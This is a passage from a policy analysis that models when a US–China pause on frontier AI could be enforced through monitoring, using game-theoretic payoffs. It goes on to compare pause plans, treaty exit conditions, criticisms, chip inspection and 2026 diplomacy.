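| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A country that breaks out of the agreement gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time. If the other side does find out in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0. Breaking out stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

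If monitoring detects a breakout at a rate of m per month, and the response window is w months, the chance of detecting it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). An undetected breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race. Deterrence therefore requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so the countries need more monitoring if the window is shorter.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. The shortest window that allows cooperation, which Gan calls the critical window, is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

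At month 18 of the pause, each country would still get 1.04 after paying for enough monitoring, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24 it would get only 0.70, so both would refuse to pay. The catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9. There may be no visible change by then, because the leader is still as far ahead as it was on the first day.

### What would move the date

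The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, the speed of the response and how alike the two countries are.

| Change to the main example | When cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | Until month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
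| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| The follower has equal computing power and relies on its own research | Never |
| Both are equal in AI and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Until month 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. In this case, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because by then the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, not because cooperation would fail. Doubling the cost instead lengthens the critical window to 13.79 months, more than the 12 months available even at the start.

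Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, relying only on its own research. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could start only if monitoring became much cheaper, and halving the cost would be enough.

If the two countries are equal in AI as well, any secret progress puts one of them ahead immediately, so whether an agreement is supportable depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement is supportable if a six-month lead is enough, but if it takes 18 months, cooperation is supportable until month 22.8. The case of equal countries matters for the United States and China because Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models only about seven months ahead of the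 best Chinese ones. Much then depends on how far Chinese companies rely on learning from American advances. Gan infers this reliance from assumed catch-up times and does not measure it.

One variant replaces the 10% and 40% risks in the main example with those of the underlying scenario, in which racing from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart development. Restarting would regain it a half share of control worth 2 points, but a 20% chance of survival reduces that to 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 points it would lose by developing. The rival knows this, so the risk of discovery does not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat to restart credible, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4.

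A much milder danger would not keep an agreement possible for longer either. If full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a pause would be worth so little that cooperation could be sustained only until month 0.1. In this model, voluntary agreements last longest when governments fear a race but would still join one if the other side cheated.

### How far to trust the model

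Month 18.9 is the result of chosen assumptions, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the timing of AI progress comes largely from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The date also depends on the follower always having 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the date can move to month 12.4.

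Even when cooperation can be sustained, racing by both governments remains an equilibrium, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. The model therefore shows when an agreement could hold, but it does not show that governments would choose one.

Governments would probably also want more monitoring than the model requires. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching an attempt at the start of the pause would need a discovery rate of ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month, which is about three and a half times the rate either country would pay for. The price of monitoring also excludes the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

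Assuming the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other, a 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the date. If computing power keeps growing while AI research is paused, a country that resumes research later can move faster. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove this cause of shorter catch-up times, although better algorithms could still shorten them.

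### Plans for ending a pause

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed scenario of how a pause might work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open.

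Most people would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say that the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the two are not directly comparable. Gan's pause begins at a much earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A's pause would also follow six years of joint regulation, which might make inspection cheaper or might give both countries far more chips to hide.

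Finke asks under what conditions an agreement's limits should be relaxed. Arms control offers little guidance, because none of the treaties Finke surveys sets criteria for ending the treaty completely, and most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

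The easiest conditions to check tend to be poor measures of safety. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies may spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety is a better condition but harder to judge. Finke describes a test in which people tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the original test would have relaxed its limits too early.

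| Plan | Main limits | Length | How the limits would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and some AI research | Possibly decades | Proven safety methods, controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project |
| Plan A | Joint regulation, then a pause | Pause from 2035 to 2040 | Planned restart |
| Finke | Computing power used in training | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and governments accept |

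Finke would let the new organisation use the first five years to work out the conditions. This is sensible because experts do not yet agree on what would make advanced AI safe. But if governments could not agree on the conditions, the limits would end unless they agreed to an extension. A government that wanted to race could therefore end the limits by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Extending the limits automatically unless most members voted against it would protect them better, though fewer governments might sign.

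Finke's plan would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began building one. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other members know when to restart. But a short notice period helps only if the withdrawing country hasn't already begun work in secret.

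### The case against an agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably reject the plan. Governments that assess the danger differently may therefore disagree about the agreement, even if they fully trust the inspectors.

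Critics also worry about the powers needed to enforce an agreement. A government that tracks chips, monitors computing and questions researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence under the control of a few people would threaten freedom more. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but less persuasive if it is decades away and governments would have the surveillance powers in the meantime.

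Even a strict agreement might not catch every secret project. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of chips inspectors miss, not the percentage. If governments traced 99% of a million chips, 10,000 would still be missing. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* raises the concern that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted.

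Other critics think Plan A is too permissive. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that limits on data centres will fail if researchers can still publish a much more efficient algorithm, and wants to restrict publication. Another participant asks what would then stop the American and Chinese governments from using such an algorithm in secret. A Plan A author replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but is open to stricter rules if governments become willing to adopt them. The author adds that the longer pause "might even be better than Plan A". The dispute is largely about how soon someone will find a way to build superintelligence with little computing power. If this is likely to happen soon, a treaty based on counting chips has little time to work.

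### Whether better inspection could keep the window open

Gan's model holds the cost of monitoring fixed for the whole pause, but that cost may fall as inspectors get better at their work. Cooperation would still be supportable at month 24 if the cost fell by only 17%, from 27 to about 22.5, and a steady fall of 10% a year would be enough. Better inspection might therefore offset the growth in computing power for a while, but not indefinitely, because the catch-up time keeps falling towards zero.

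Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, then develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips to show whether someone is training a model or only running one. They warn that remote checks are at an early stage and cannot work reliably unless inspectors know where the chips are. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could help governments verify agreements without revealing other secrets, which would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. But AI capable of this may arrive only after the systems that governments wanted to prevent.

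Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows. But governments might stop after these easy steps while training becomes cheaper and chips spread.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement committed the two governments to talk but did not limit what either could build.

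On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Auditors might gain experience that later helps treaty inspectors, but the accord is not legally enforceable and does not apply to Chinese companies.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. If that is still true, the window could close without either government having missed a chance at an agreement, because no terms would have been acceptable to both. But leaders can change their minds, and might do so quickly after a serious accident or convincing evidence of danger.

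The six Cold War talks produced about 0.13 agreements a year. If the dialogue became a negotiation over limits and moved at that pace, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing an agreement by the end of 2029, the year Plan A needs one. Given the uncertainty in that rate, the chance could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The real chance is probably below one in three, because the two governments have not yet agreed to negotiate limits and Plan A would require much more inspection than most of the Cold War agreements did.
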